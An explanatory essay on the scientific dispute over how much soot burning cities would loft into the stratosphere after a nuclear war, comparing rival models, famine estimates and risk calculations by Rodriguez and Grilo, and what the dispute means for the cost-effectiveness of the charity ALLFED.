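# The dispute over nuclear winter severity and ALLFED's cost-effectiveness

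## How burning cities could cause famine, and why ALLFED's case depends on it

Nuclear winter is the global cooling and darkening that soot from burning cities could cause for years after a nuclear war. The idea dates from the early 1980s, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks (1982) estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block, and Richard Turco and colleagues (1983) calculated the cooling that would follow. The main danger is hunger, because a war that killed tens of millions of people directly might also ruin harvests and starve many more in countries that took no part in it. Scientists disagree about how many would starve, largely because they disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air.

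The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a charity that prepares for such a famine. David Denkenberger, an engineer, co-founded it in 2017, three years after he and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book on how humanity could eat if the sun dimmed. ALLFED mainly studies resilient foods, which people could produce at scale with little sunlight or in the cold, such as seaweed and protein that bacteria make from natural gas. It also studies simple greenhouses and moving hardy crops to places that would stay warm enough. It wants governments and companies to test these measures and plan for them before a catastrophe, and it argues that funding this work is among the best uses of charitable money.

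That argument multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the number of famine deaths and by the share of those deaths that preparation would avert. The amount of soot affects the number of famine deaths, but not proportionally, because stocks and trade can cover a slightly poor harvest but not several years of very bad ones. A huge volcanic eruption could also dim the sun, so ALLFED's work would keep some value even if burning cities had little effect on the climate. However, its case rests mainly on nuclear war.

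### From detonation to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress called for, traces how nuclear weapons could affect the food supply. A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that ignites combustible material over a wide area. The blast wave then breaks buildings open and starts more fires by rupturing gas lines and damaging equipment. If enough of these fires burn at once, they can merge into a firestorm, a single fire with a strong rising column that draws in air from all sides. Researchers have inferred four conditions for a firestorm from the fires of the Second World War, which the National Academies repeat: at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of at least about 1.3 square kilometres. Hiroshima burned in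 a firestorm, while the conventional bombing of Tokyo caused a conflagration, in which wind drives a moving front of flame.

Both kinds of fire make soot, or black carbon, the dark part of smoke that absorbs sunlight. Researchers measure it in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million metric tons. How long soot lasts depends on how high it gets. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and other weather remove it in about a week. In the stratosphere, which lies above the weather, it can stay for years. A fire's own heat rarely carries much smoke that high. According to the National Academies, only about 5% of the smoke in Turco's main 1983 scenario entered the stratosphere directly.

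Soot can rise the rest of the way by self-lofting. It absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which becomes lighter and rises, carrying the soot with it. The soot keeps absorbing sunlight as it climbs, so the heating continues. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached 12 kilometres in a fire-fed cloud, then climbed to 23 kilometres over the next two months, according to *Nuclear Famine*, a briefing by Bivens for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. A burning city might therefore only need to lift its soot as far as the upper troposphere.

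Once the soot has spread around the globe, less sunlight reaches the ground. The surface cools, less water evaporates, and rainfall declines. Frosts last later into spring and start earlier in autumn, so some crops no longer have time to ripen. Crop losses are worst in the temperate north, which includes the grain belts of North America, Europe, Russia and China. Whether people then starve depends on food stocks, what else they can eat, and whether countries with food to spare keep selling it.

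### Counting the soot

Six factors give the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere:

**M = N × A × L × B × E × S**

The middle four terms are a standard way to estimate pollution from burning vegetation, which the National Academies apply to cities. N scales the estimate up to a whole war, and S limits it to the soot that rises high enough to affect the climate.

Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and Alan Robock of Rutgers University lead the Rutgers-Colorado group, which has produced most of the predictions of severe cooling. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues published inputs for modelling a war of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, which later work has usually treated as a war between India and Pakistan. They had no inventory of what cities around the world contain, so they estimated fuel from population.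 They divided an estimate of all the burnable material in the developed world around 1980 by the population, which gave about 11 tons per person, and multiplied that by the population density in each cell of a map. Instead of a map, the example below uses a single round density of 20,000 people per square kilometre, the paper's figure for the parts of Hamburg that burned in the Second World War.

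| Factor | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N, number of fires | One city fire for each explosion | 100 |
| A, area burned | Ground that each fire covers | 13 km², as at Hiroshima |
| L, fuel load | Mass of burnable material per unit of ground area | 220,000 tons per km² (20,000 people × 11 tons) |
| B, fraction burned | Share of the fuel that the fire consumes | 1 |
| E, soot emitted | Tons of soot per ton of fuel burned | 0.02 |
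| S, fraction reaching the stratosphere | Share of the soot that survives the ascent | 0.8 |

The first three factors give 286 million tons of fuel, and applying the last three gives 4.6 million tons (4.6 Tg) of soot.

Several of these values are on the high side. A fraction burned of 1 means that all the fuel burns, which is roughly right for a firestorm but not for less intense fires. The 0.8 accounts only for soot lost to "black rain" from the fire's own cloud, so using it for S assumes that self-lofting delivers all the remaining soot. The amount of soot also depends on what burns. Wood makes up 83% of the fuel in the inventory Toon and colleagues used but produces only about 40% of the soot; oil products, plastics and asphalt roofing produce the rest. A concrete city with little stored oil would therefore emit less soot than its population suggests.

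The fuel load is even harder to estimate. Toon and colleagues conceded that poorer countries may have less fuel per person, and they had found little direct research on India or Pakistan. In surveys listed by the National Academies, homes in the Indian city of Kanpur held an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor, and offices in Islamabad held 32 kg. The example requires 220 kg per square metre of ground. At Kanpur's figure, that would take about seven storeys of building across the whole burned area, including streets, unless vehicles, shops and fuel depots made up the difference. However, estimates for the burned districts of Hamburg range from 120 to 470 kg per square metre, so a dense city can hold that much.

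Because the factors multiply, modest disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the total. Halving the fuel load, the fraction burned, the soot emitted and the fraction reaching the stratosphere cuts the total to a sixteenth, or about 0.3 Tg.

### From soot to lost harvests

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues put 5 Tg of soot into a NASA climate model, in a single column of air over Pakistan roughly 9 to 13 kilometres up. This was their standard case, and it was the top of the 1 to 5 Tg range that their companion work on fires had given for the war. They ran the ten-year simulation three times and compared the average with a run that had no soot.

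In the simulations, the soot rose almost to the top of the stratosphere. It took six years to fall to 37% of its starting mass, compared with one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption. Average sunlight at the surface fell by as much as 15 watts per square metre. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, the largest of the century by this measure, reduced it by about 4. The world was 1.25°C cooler for several years and still 0.5°C cooler after ten. Farmland in North America and Eurasia cooled by several degrees, and global rainfall dropped by about a tenth.

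Robock and colleagues also simulated releasing the soot in the lower troposphere. About half of it was gone within 15 days, but the other half still rose into the stratosphere. With 1 Tg of soot instead of 5, the changes in temperature and rainfall after one year were about a fifth as large. That is a cooling of perhaps a quarter of a degree, which is hard to connect with a global famine. They acknowledged that the model's grid was coarse for simulating rising smoke, and that they had treated the soot as pure black carbon, although real smoke might contain more reflective material. They asked other groups to repeat the work with other models.

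Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019), from the same circle of researchers, simulated a war between the United States and Russia with 150 Tg of soot, thirty times as much. They used a newer climate model and compared its results with the NASA model's. Summer temperatures in this scenario would stay below freezing for years across much of the Northern Hemisphere, as Bivens reports, and no plausible stock of grain would last that long.

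For the smaller war, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) fed the climate results into six crop models. According to the National Academies' summary, with 5 Tg of soot, average losses for the major crops ranged from 3% to 16% over the first five years, with the heaviest damage north of 30 degrees latitude. These figures include only the effects of the weather, not shortages of fertilizer, fuel, seed or labour.

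### From lost harvests to deaths

The death tolls that ALLFED and others quote come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. It gave the first estimates to combine climate, crops, fisheries and national diets, and it covers six amounts of soot. The figures below come from Bivens, except for the last death toll, which comes from *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), a news report on the paper.

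| War | Soot | Global cooling | Famine deaths by end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 1.3°C | 260 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | 2.5°C | 930 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 Tg | 4.5°C | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan, 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 5.5°C | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan, 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 6.5°C | 2.5 billion |
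| United States–Russia | 150 Tg | Summers below freezing in much of the north | More than 5 billion |

The headline figure of more than 2 billion deaths after an India–Pakistan war comes from the two largest regional cases. The larger of these assumes 500 weapons, while Bivens estimates that each country has about 150.

Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop, so each country would live on what it could still grow and catch. They let people slaughter the livestock and eat the animals' feed, and they tested the effect of wasting less food at home. They counted, country by country, how many people would stay below 1,911 kilocalories a day, and treated them as dead by the end of the second year. World population in the model was 6.7 billion, the figure Bivens gives for their 2010 data.

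The halt in trade causes many of the deaths in the mildest case. In a second, country-level table from Bivens, whose totals are somewhat higher, 79 million of Japan's 127 million people die after a 5 Tg war. Japan starves in the model because it imports much of its food and the imports have stopped; crop losses of 3% to 16% could not cause that many deaths by themselves. Norway, another importer, loses 3.6 million of its 4.9 million people, while the United States and Australia, which export food, have no deaths. With more soot, lost harvests become the main cause of death, and American deaths rise abruptly from zero at 27 Tg to 131 million at 37 Tg.

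A complete halt is a pessimistic assumption, though governments do ban exports when food runs short, as several did in the rice crisis of 2007–2008. Xia's team also left out factors that would make the famine worse, including radioactive fallout, crop damage from ultraviolet light, and the breakdown of supply chains and public order. Available food doesn't always reach the hungry, either. Bivens notes that in the Bengal famine of 1943, supply fell by only 5%, yet panic buying drove up prices and 3 million people died.

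Xia's team stopped short of modelling the adaptations that ALLFED promotes, such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses, and making food from seaweed or natural gas. This makes the team's death tolls useful to ALLFED as a baseline for what might happen if nobody prepared. Researchers at ALLFED have since modelled the opposite extreme, with trade maintained and rapid, large-scale adaptation, and concluded that the world could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths (Rivers and colleagues, 2024). They have an interest in that conclusion, and it depends on an untested degree of international cooperation.

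These climate and crop simulations take the amount of soot as an input and don't simulate the burning cities. Robock's team entered 5 Tg, Coupe's entered 150 Tg, and Xia's took six amounts from earlier work, so their results can't show that a war would produce that much soot. Even the group's best-known opponents, Jon Reisner and co-authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018), got marked cooling when they put 5 Tg into the stratosphere in their own climate model. Temperatures near the surface fell by up to 2°C, as the National Academies report. But when Reisner's team also simulated the fires, only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose above 12 kilometres, too little to change the climate measurably.

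## Whether smoke from burning cities reaches the stratosphere

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner's team used the Rutgers-Colorado group's scenario of 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons exploding over India and Pakistan. The team's test with 5 Tg of soot showed that the two groups roughly agree about what soot does once it is high in the air. The groups disagree about whether a burning city would lift it that high.

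### The Los Alamos fire model

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the two groups' methods. The Los Alamos team simulated one explosion 324 metres above a "generic suburb" of Atlanta, Georgia, covering a 10-by-10-kilometre area. They chose Atlanta because they had good data on its buildings and vegetation and, as employees of a nuclear weapons laboratory, were reluctant to target a foreign city. In the model, the flash started fires at 400,000 points, which merged into one large fire in dry, stable air. The model left out fires from broken gas lines, and only wooden buildings could burn completely. It also turned all the carbon in the burning fuel into soot, unlike real fires. Simulating 40 minutes of fire took 5,000 processors about four days.

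For 100 such fires, the model produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the other group's 5 Tg. But only about 6% of it rose directly above 12 kilometres, which the team treated as the upper limit of weather. Most stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. Some of the rest rose later as sunlight warmed it. If about 22% of all the soot survived, 0.8 Tg would remain. That is consistent with the simulation, in which the soot lasted about as long as 1 Tg had in earlier models.

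The effect on global temperature was distinguishable from natural variation only in the first five years, and it was strongest in the far north. Reisner and colleagues found no nuclear winter in any of their runs. Michael Mills and colleagues (2014), who are on the other side of the dispute, had run the same climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed in the upper troposphere. In their simulations, 60% to 70% of it reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks, and the effects could last more than two decades.

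### Four objections and the replies

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critique in 2019, and Reisner's team answered it in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). The critics mainly objected that the Atlanta suburb contained too little fuel. They calculated that it had 1.4 kg per square metre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion and 9.1 kg per square metre across the whole simulated area. A firestorm needs about 40 kg per square metre. Their population-based fuel estimates for Indian and Pakistani targets were all more than ten times higher than Atlanta's.

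Reisner's team responded with two more simulations. One had 40 kg of fuel per square metre and the other had 726 kg, near the top of Toon's range for South Asian targets.

| Simulation | Fuel per square metre | Soot from 100 fires | Soot reaching the stratosphere within 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | About 10 kg | 3.7 Tg | 0.20–0.24 Tg (about 6%) |
| More fuel, 2019 | 40 kg | 8.5 Tg | 0.46 Tg (5%) |
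| Most fuel, 2019 | 726 kg | 23.8 Tg | 1.53 Tg (6%) |

The 726 kg simulation did produce a firestorm, with air moving at nearly 180 metres per second. But about seventy times as much fuel made only six times as much soot, because the fire ran short of oxygen, and the share of soot reaching the stratosphere hardly changed. The largest fire put 1.5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere within 40 minutes, and more would have followed as sunlight warmed the soot below. However, the team added that all these soot figures were 10 to 100 times too high, since only a small part of burning fuel becomes soot. Correcting for this reduces the 1.5 Tg to between 0.015 and 0.15 Tg.

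The critics also said the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues answered that it blew at 2.4 metres per second near the ground, below the limit of 3.6. However, *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) gave the surface wind in Reisner's simulation as 6 metres per second. Toon and Bardeen co-wrote that paper, so the two sides still disagreed about a basic setting of the model.

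A more serious objection was that Reisner's team had simulated dry air, which left out latent heat, the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. This heat makes a rising plume lighter, so it rises higher, and ordinary thunderstorms get most of their lift this way. Reisner's team agreed that the effect needed more research, but pointed out that condensation also produces rain, which might remove more of the soot than the 20% that the other group assumed.

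Finally, the critics thought a 40-minute simulation was too short, because the wartime fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. Reisner's team replied that paper and other thin materials burn within about half an hour and produce most of the soot that can rise high enough to matter. Furniture and other thick materials burn or smoulder for longer, but in their view less of that soot rises high. Nobody measured how the smoke from Hiroshima changed from hour to hour, so the team's argument rests on the model. In the 726 kg simulation, most of the fuel had not yet burned when the run ended, so a longer run could give a considerably different result.

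Reisner's team also conceded that their original fire was not a firestorm, although they had called it one in the 2018 abstract. They argued that firestorms were unlikely in India and Pakistan because the blast would knock down concrete buildings and the rubble would smother the flames. They may have overstated the amount of rubble, since destroying a heavily built concrete building takes about 20 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, four times as much as destroying a typical house. But they were right that a nuclear explosion does not always start a firestorm. Nagasaki did not have one, probably because of its uneven terrain.

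### How moisture lifts a plume

Later studies tested the effect of moist air. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated fires based on those in Hiroshima and Hamburg. The study came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons. When the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and had no effect on average global climate. When 100 simultaneous fires burned 160 kg per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Without the latent heat released by condensing moisture, the smoke collected at about 8 kilometres instead of 15.

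The Livermore team set soot emissions at 5 Tg for every 100 fires to match the Rutgers-Colorado studies, rather than calculating how much soot the fires would make. Its results therefore support the Rutgers-Colorado group's view of how high smoke can rise, but are not independent evidence for that group's estimate of the amount of soot.

Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, explained in 2022 why dry plumes fall short of the stratosphere. Dry air cools by about 10°C for every kilometre it rises. In their basic example, the surrounding air gets 6°C colder with each kilometre of height, so the plume loses 4°C of its extra warmth per kilometre and stops rising when it is no warmer than the air around it. To rise from 1 kilometre to a tropical stratosphere at 15 kilometres, it would have to start about 4 × 14 = 56°C warmer than its surroundings, which they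 round to 60°C.

Mixing with cooler air raises that requirement, especially for narrow plumes. A fire with a radius of 10 kilometres would need a plume about 66°C warmer than the surrounding air, and one with a radius of 1 kilometre would need a plume about 300°C warmer. Yet the dry plumes in their simulations were only 20 to 25°C warmer at a height of 1 kilometre. Even for a very large and intense fire, they estimated a difference of 32°C, about half of what it would need.

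Tarshish and Romps then recreated the Los Alamos fire as closely as they could, though not with its exact heat output. In dry air, the soot gathered about 5 kilometres up. At 70% relative humidity, it reached 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began in that simulation. It rose at least that high whenever humidity was above 50%, but moisture made little difference at 20% or less. A war in South Asia's humid monsoon might therefore send soot higher than the same war in the dry season. Redfern and colleagues also found that moisture affected smoke height more than wind or air stability did, although their fires burned logging debris and never became firestorms.

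These results cast doubt on Los Alamos's use of dry air, but they don't show how much soot would reach the stratosphere, because Tarshish and Romps did not simulate rain washing it out. Their moist plume rose to the stratosphere with about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, slightly less than the amount that had no climate effect in the Livermore study. The speed of burning may explain part of the difference. Tarshish and Romps assumed that the fuel would burn in about an hour, releasing 40 kilowatts of heat per square metre, while the weakest Livermore fires released 10.

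### Smoke from real fires

On August 12, 2017, wildfires in British Columbia produced five huge storm clouds at nearly the same time, and smoke from them climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres, according to NOAA's *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere* (2019). Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, compared satellite and balloon measurements with a climate model. They could explain the rapid rise only if soot was heating the plume, even though soot made up just 2% of the smoke.

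This was the first time anyone had observed the rise that researchers predicted in the 1980s, according to Toon in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019). The observation is good evidence for self-lofting from 12 kilometres upwards. The smoke's lifetime was also 40% shorter than in a standard model that left out the chemical breakdown of organic material. Toon acknowledged that the cooling in a nuclear winter might end somewhat earlier than models had predicted.

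The Canadian fires don't show whether a burning city would lift its soot to 12 kilometres, and Reisner's team regards such wildfire clouds as exceptional. The amounts of smoke were also small. Even the Australian fires of 2019–2020, which burned about 74,000 square kilometres, put only 0.4 to 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. If 2% of that was soot, as in Canada, the soot came to less than 0.02 Tg.

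Dark smoke does not always rise to the stratosphere, as Kuwait's oil fires showed. In 1991, Iraqi forces set more than 600 oil wells alight, and Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the 1983 nuclear winter paper, predicted that the smoke might disrupt the Asian monsoon. It did not, as Andreev (2026) recalls in *Опасения подтверждаются* ("Fears Are Confirmed"), an article for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight in the region, but it stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon left the air.

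The Kuwait oil fires count against the idea that soot warmed by sunlight will rise into the stratosphere from almost any height, as about half of it did when the Rutgers-Colorado group simulated releasing it at low altitude. But the Kuwait fires are a poor test of a firestorm, because the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires rather than one hot area several kilometres wide. Each fire had a narrow plume that would quickly mix with cooler air.

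The city fires of the Second World War are a closer comparison. Between February and August 1945, American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of Japanese cities, about 35 times the area burned at Hiroshima. In *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018), Robock and Zambri estimated that these fires put about 0.5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, but called the figure extremely uncertain. They assumed that half the soot in the upper troposphere rose no further, partly because many of the fires burned at night.

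That much soot should have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Average land temperatures did fall by about 0.1°C in 1945, but this was within normal variation. Ocean temperatures could not show whether the smoke had caused cooling, because wartime crews had changed how they measured them. Two mountain observatories, in Chile and California, recorded weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945, but the 1944 dip came before nearly all the Japanese fires. Robock and Zambri concluded that they could not detect a cooling from the smoke. The expected effect was so small that this result is consistent both with their theory and with little soot having reached the stratosphere.

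### The Enola Gay's log

In 2026, Romps and colleagues published a new estimate in *Geophysical Research Letters* of how high Hiroshima's smoke rose. Earlier estimates relied on photographs, but the American crews took few, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The clouds of Hiroshima* (2026). Romps's team instead used the flight log of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. The plane's navigator, Theodore Van Kirk, wrote "cloud gone" at 10:52, 97 minutes after the explosion.

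Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, explains how the team used those words to work out a minimum height for the cloud. When the crew lost sight of it, the aircraft was 750 to 764 kilometres from Hiroshima, flying at about 7,440 metres. A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had limited the crew's view. The top of the cloud must therefore still have been above the horizon, so it was at least tall enough to be visible from that distance.

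If light travelled in straight lines, the horizon from an aircraft at that altitude would be about 308 kilometres away. Hiroshima was roughly 450 kilometres beyond that horizon, so the Earth's curve would hide anything there lower than about 16 kilometres. But air bends light downwards, which lets people see somewhat farther, so a cloud lower than that could have been visible.

To calculate this bending, the team estimated the temperature and pressure of the air that day from three historical weather reconstructions. They then ran 100,000 simulations, varying the aircraft's position, its altitude and the state of the atmosphere. They concluded with 95% confidence that the cloud had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

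The result depends on which cloud the crew was watching. According to a note in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hiroshima Log of the Enola Gay*, Van Kirk meant the mushroom cloud. A 15-kiloton explosion sends its own cloud up to 10 to 13 kilometres even without a fire, so if the note is right, we can infer nothing about the firestorm from a height of 11.3 kilometres. The crew seems more likely to have been watching smoke, since the fire was still feeding its plume long after the explosion. People have confused the two before, as with a famous picture of Hiroshima's "mushroom cloud" that shows smoke from the fires, according to Gizmodo's *Mushroom Cloud in Iconic Photo of Hiroshima Is Not Actually a Mushroom Cloud*. Still, the 95% confidence does not account for the possibility that the crew meant the mushroom cloud, or that the memorandum was wrong about the haze.

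If the cloud was smoke, the finding weakens the case that a city firestorm leaves nearly all its soot low in the atmosphere. The top of the plume, at 11.3 kilometres, would be within the layer where the Rutgers-Colorado group released soot in its climate models, about 9 to 13 kilometres up. However, that is still in the upper troposphere. Over India and Pakistan, the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres, so soot at 11.3 kilometres would have to rise at least about 5 kilometres more by self-lofting to reach it.

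The method also gives only the height of the cloud's visible top, not the amount of soot in the cloud, and most of the soot might have been far below. Hiroshima was a largely wooden city, with perhaps 100 kg of fuel per square metre, so its smoke may be a poor guide to what a modern concrete city would produce.

### Institutional interests

Both camps have reasons to prefer their own conclusions. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for those weapons, helped fund Reisner's 2018 study. A finding that a regional war would barely affect the climate makes the weapons look less dangerous to the rest of the world. On the other side, Toon co-wrote the 1983 nuclear winter paper, and he and Robock have defended the theory for decades. Robock and Zambri also made a strong moral judgment in a climate paper, calling the American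 bombing of Japan "genocidal".

These interests are a reason to examine each group's assumptions, such as the choice of an Atlanta suburb or the use of population to estimate fuel. But they don't reliably predict the results. The same weapons agency helped fund the Livermore study, which found that soot from large firestorms could reach the stratosphere, and Robock himself published the inconclusive search for wartime cooling. Knowing who paid for a simulation also doesn't establish how much fuel there is in Karachi or Delhi, or how much of it would burn. Researchers could investigate both with building surveys and fire tests.

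## Reviews and estimates that weigh the rival findings

The US Congress requested the National Academies' review in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. It wanted an independent assessment of how nuclear wars of various sizes would affect the environment, societies and economies over the following weeks to decades, excluding the effects of radioactive fallout. The committee first used classified information to evaluate models of what the explosions and fires would emit. It then reviewed the unclassified research on every step from the explosions to their effects on society, and published its report in June 2025.

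The National Academies committee drew up four scenarios for other researchers to use: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire all their weapons. The committee thought they would more likely fire about half, because a country at war would keep some to defend itself against others.

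These scenarios are much smaller than the ones behind the highest death tolls. The Rutgers-Colorado group's 150 Tg case has 4,400 explosions, and its worst India–Pakistan case has 500. But fewer explosions would not reduce the soot proportionally, because that group assumes attackers hit the most populous places first.

The committee found large uncertainties at nearly every step:

| Step | Main uncertainties |
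|---|---|
| Use of weapons | How many explosions, where, and in what season and weather |
| Ignition | Whether the blast puts out fires or starts more of them |
| Fire and emissions | How much fuel cities hold, how rubble burns, and how much soot each ton of fuel makes |
| Rise of the smoke | How the fire's size and heat change over time, and how much soot rain removes |
| Effects on society | How governments, markets and trade networks respond |

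The committee had more confidence in climate simulations than in models of fires, ecosystems or societies. It warned that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate what any of its four war scenarios would do to the climate or the food supply. Ross (2025) observed in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the committee also mostly avoided judging which rival studies were more credible. The review therefore gives no death toll that a charity or funder could use.

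The National Academies mainly recommended comparison projects, in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do. The National Academies suggested that the researchers working on each step pass a lower and an upper bound to those working on the next, which would show where the groups really disagree. This would require more cooperation than exists now. According to Ross, scientists at the US weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the university researchers who study the same question.

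Sixteen months after the review, Toon complained in the abstract for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), that no federal agency had developed a research programme. The government has paid for individual studies, including those at Los Alamos and Livermore, but these don't amount to the coordinated effort the committee wanted. The next major review will come from a United Nations scientific panel, which Ross expected to report in 2027, and will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with arms control.

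### Rodriguez's estimate for a US–Russia war

Individual analysts have been more willing to give numbers. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez published a series of estimates for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, including the chance of war and the number of famine deaths.

For the chance of war, she combined the historical record, a study of near misses, three surveys of experts, and predictions by people with strong forecasting records. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) gives these annual probabilities:

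| Evidence | Any nuclear war | US–Russia nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| One war with nuclear weapons in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| Near misses | | 0.9% |
| Expert survey, 2005 | 2.1–2.2% | |
| Expert survey, 2008 (at least a million deaths) | 0.39% | |
| Expert survey, 2015 | | 0.24% |
| Forecasters, 2018 | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| **Rodriguez's combined estimate** | **1.1%** | **0.38%** |

The 0.38% is the simple average of the three US–Russia figures, and the near-miss study accounts for more than three-quarters of it. Without that study, the average would be about 0.13%. The study gave a range of 0.02% to 7% and assumed that past false alarms could have ended in war. Rodriguez noted that many of these alarms ended when officers found no other sign of an attack. This might mean that the world was lucky, or that the safeguards work. All of this evidence predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine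 in 2022.

Rodriguez expected both the United States and Russia to attack military targets first, because attacking cities would invite retaliation in kind and would plainly break international law. Better accuracy has also made military targets easier to destroy. A US submarine-launched missile once had a 9% chance of destroying a missile silo and now has about a 90% chance, according to Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (2019). She expected a first strike to involve about 1,300 American or 1,100 Russian warheads.

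Neither country could disarm the other this way. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that 990 to 1,500 American warheads, mostly on submarines, and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Both sides could therefore still destroy cities if the war escalated. Rodriguez was very unsure whether they would, and put the chance at 7% to 81% for Russia and 5% to 59% for the United States.

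The choice of targets matters because cities contain far more fuel than the land around missile silos. She estimated that attacks on military targets would produce about 9 Tg of smoke, mostly from targets in or near cities, while a war aimed only at cities would produce about 79 Tg. Weighing the possibilities, she estimated about 31 Tg, with a 90% range of 14 to 68 Tg. She based her smoke estimates on the Rutgers-Colorado group's figures, adjusted for larger weapons, and warned that the expected harm could be substantially lower if that group was wrong.

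Finally, she drew an S-shaped curve relating smoke to famine deaths. The curve rises slowly while people can still adapt, then steeply, and levels off when nearly everyone has starved. She estimated 5.5 billion deaths, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 7.5 billion.

In December 2019, after other researchers had commented on her work, Rodriguez corrected three faulty formulas, which lowered her smoke estimate from 20 to 16 Tg. The estimate then rose to about 30 Tg because she stopped excluding the largest possible wars, allowed for several warheads on each big city, and counted military sites near cities. Her estimated chance of exceeding 50 Tg, which she treated as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%. Her estimate of deaths from the explosions themselves rose from 35 million to 51 million.

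### Grilo's much lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, then a contractor for ALLFED, made his own calculation in 2023. He wanted to give the Rutgers-Colorado and Los Alamos groups equal weight, and he took most of his assumptions about the war from predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Step | Grilo's value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear attack before 2050 | 32% |
| Chance that it leads to a large war (at least 1,070 explosions) | 10.3% |
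| Average number of explosions in a large war | 2,090 |
| Share of explosions aimed at cities | 21.5% |
| Average size of weapon | 189 kilotons |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere per kiloton used on cities | 0.00026 Tg |
| **Total soot in the stratosphere** | **22.1 Tg** |
| Share of humanity that starves because of the cooling | 4.43% |
| **Famine deaths in a large war** | **392 million** |

The first two rows give a 3.3% chance of a large war before 2050. Multiplying this by 392 million deaths gives 12.9 million expected deaths. This is an average over all possible futures, most of which have no large war and therefore none of these deaths.

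To compare this with Rodriguez's work, Grilo reran her model with a larger future population, which raised her average toll to 6.69 billion. Her 0.38% a year comes to a 9.4% chance of a US–Russia war before 2050. Together these imply 630 million expected deaths, 49 times his own figure. The gap comes from three inputs:

| Input | Rodriguez | Grilo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war before 2050 | 9.4% | 3.3% | 2.9 |
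| Soot | 31 Tg | 22.1 Tg | 1.4 |
| Deaths per Tg of soot | 216 million | 17.7 million | 12 |

The dispute over soot explains little of this gap, because the two analysts ended up with similar amounts. Grilo put the chance of a nuclear attack at 32%, higher than the 25% that Rodriguez's 1.1% a year implies. But he thought that most nuclear attacks would not lead to a large war, whereas she assumed that a US–Russia war would begin with a strike of about a thousand warheads.

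The largest difference is in deaths per Tg, and Rodriguez's estimate looks too high. She wrote three years before Xia's team published its famine model and had only a few rough estimates to guide her curve. One of them counted up to 2 billion people with insecure food supplies as likely to starve after a limited war. Xia's results imply about 1.7 billion deaths from 31 Tg, or a quarter of the population in that model. Rodriguez's 5.5 billion was nearly three-quarters of the population in hers and is close to Xia's toll for 150 Tg. Her 50 Tg threshold also looks less like a point of near-extinction, since more than 4 billion people survive in Xia's 47 Tg case.

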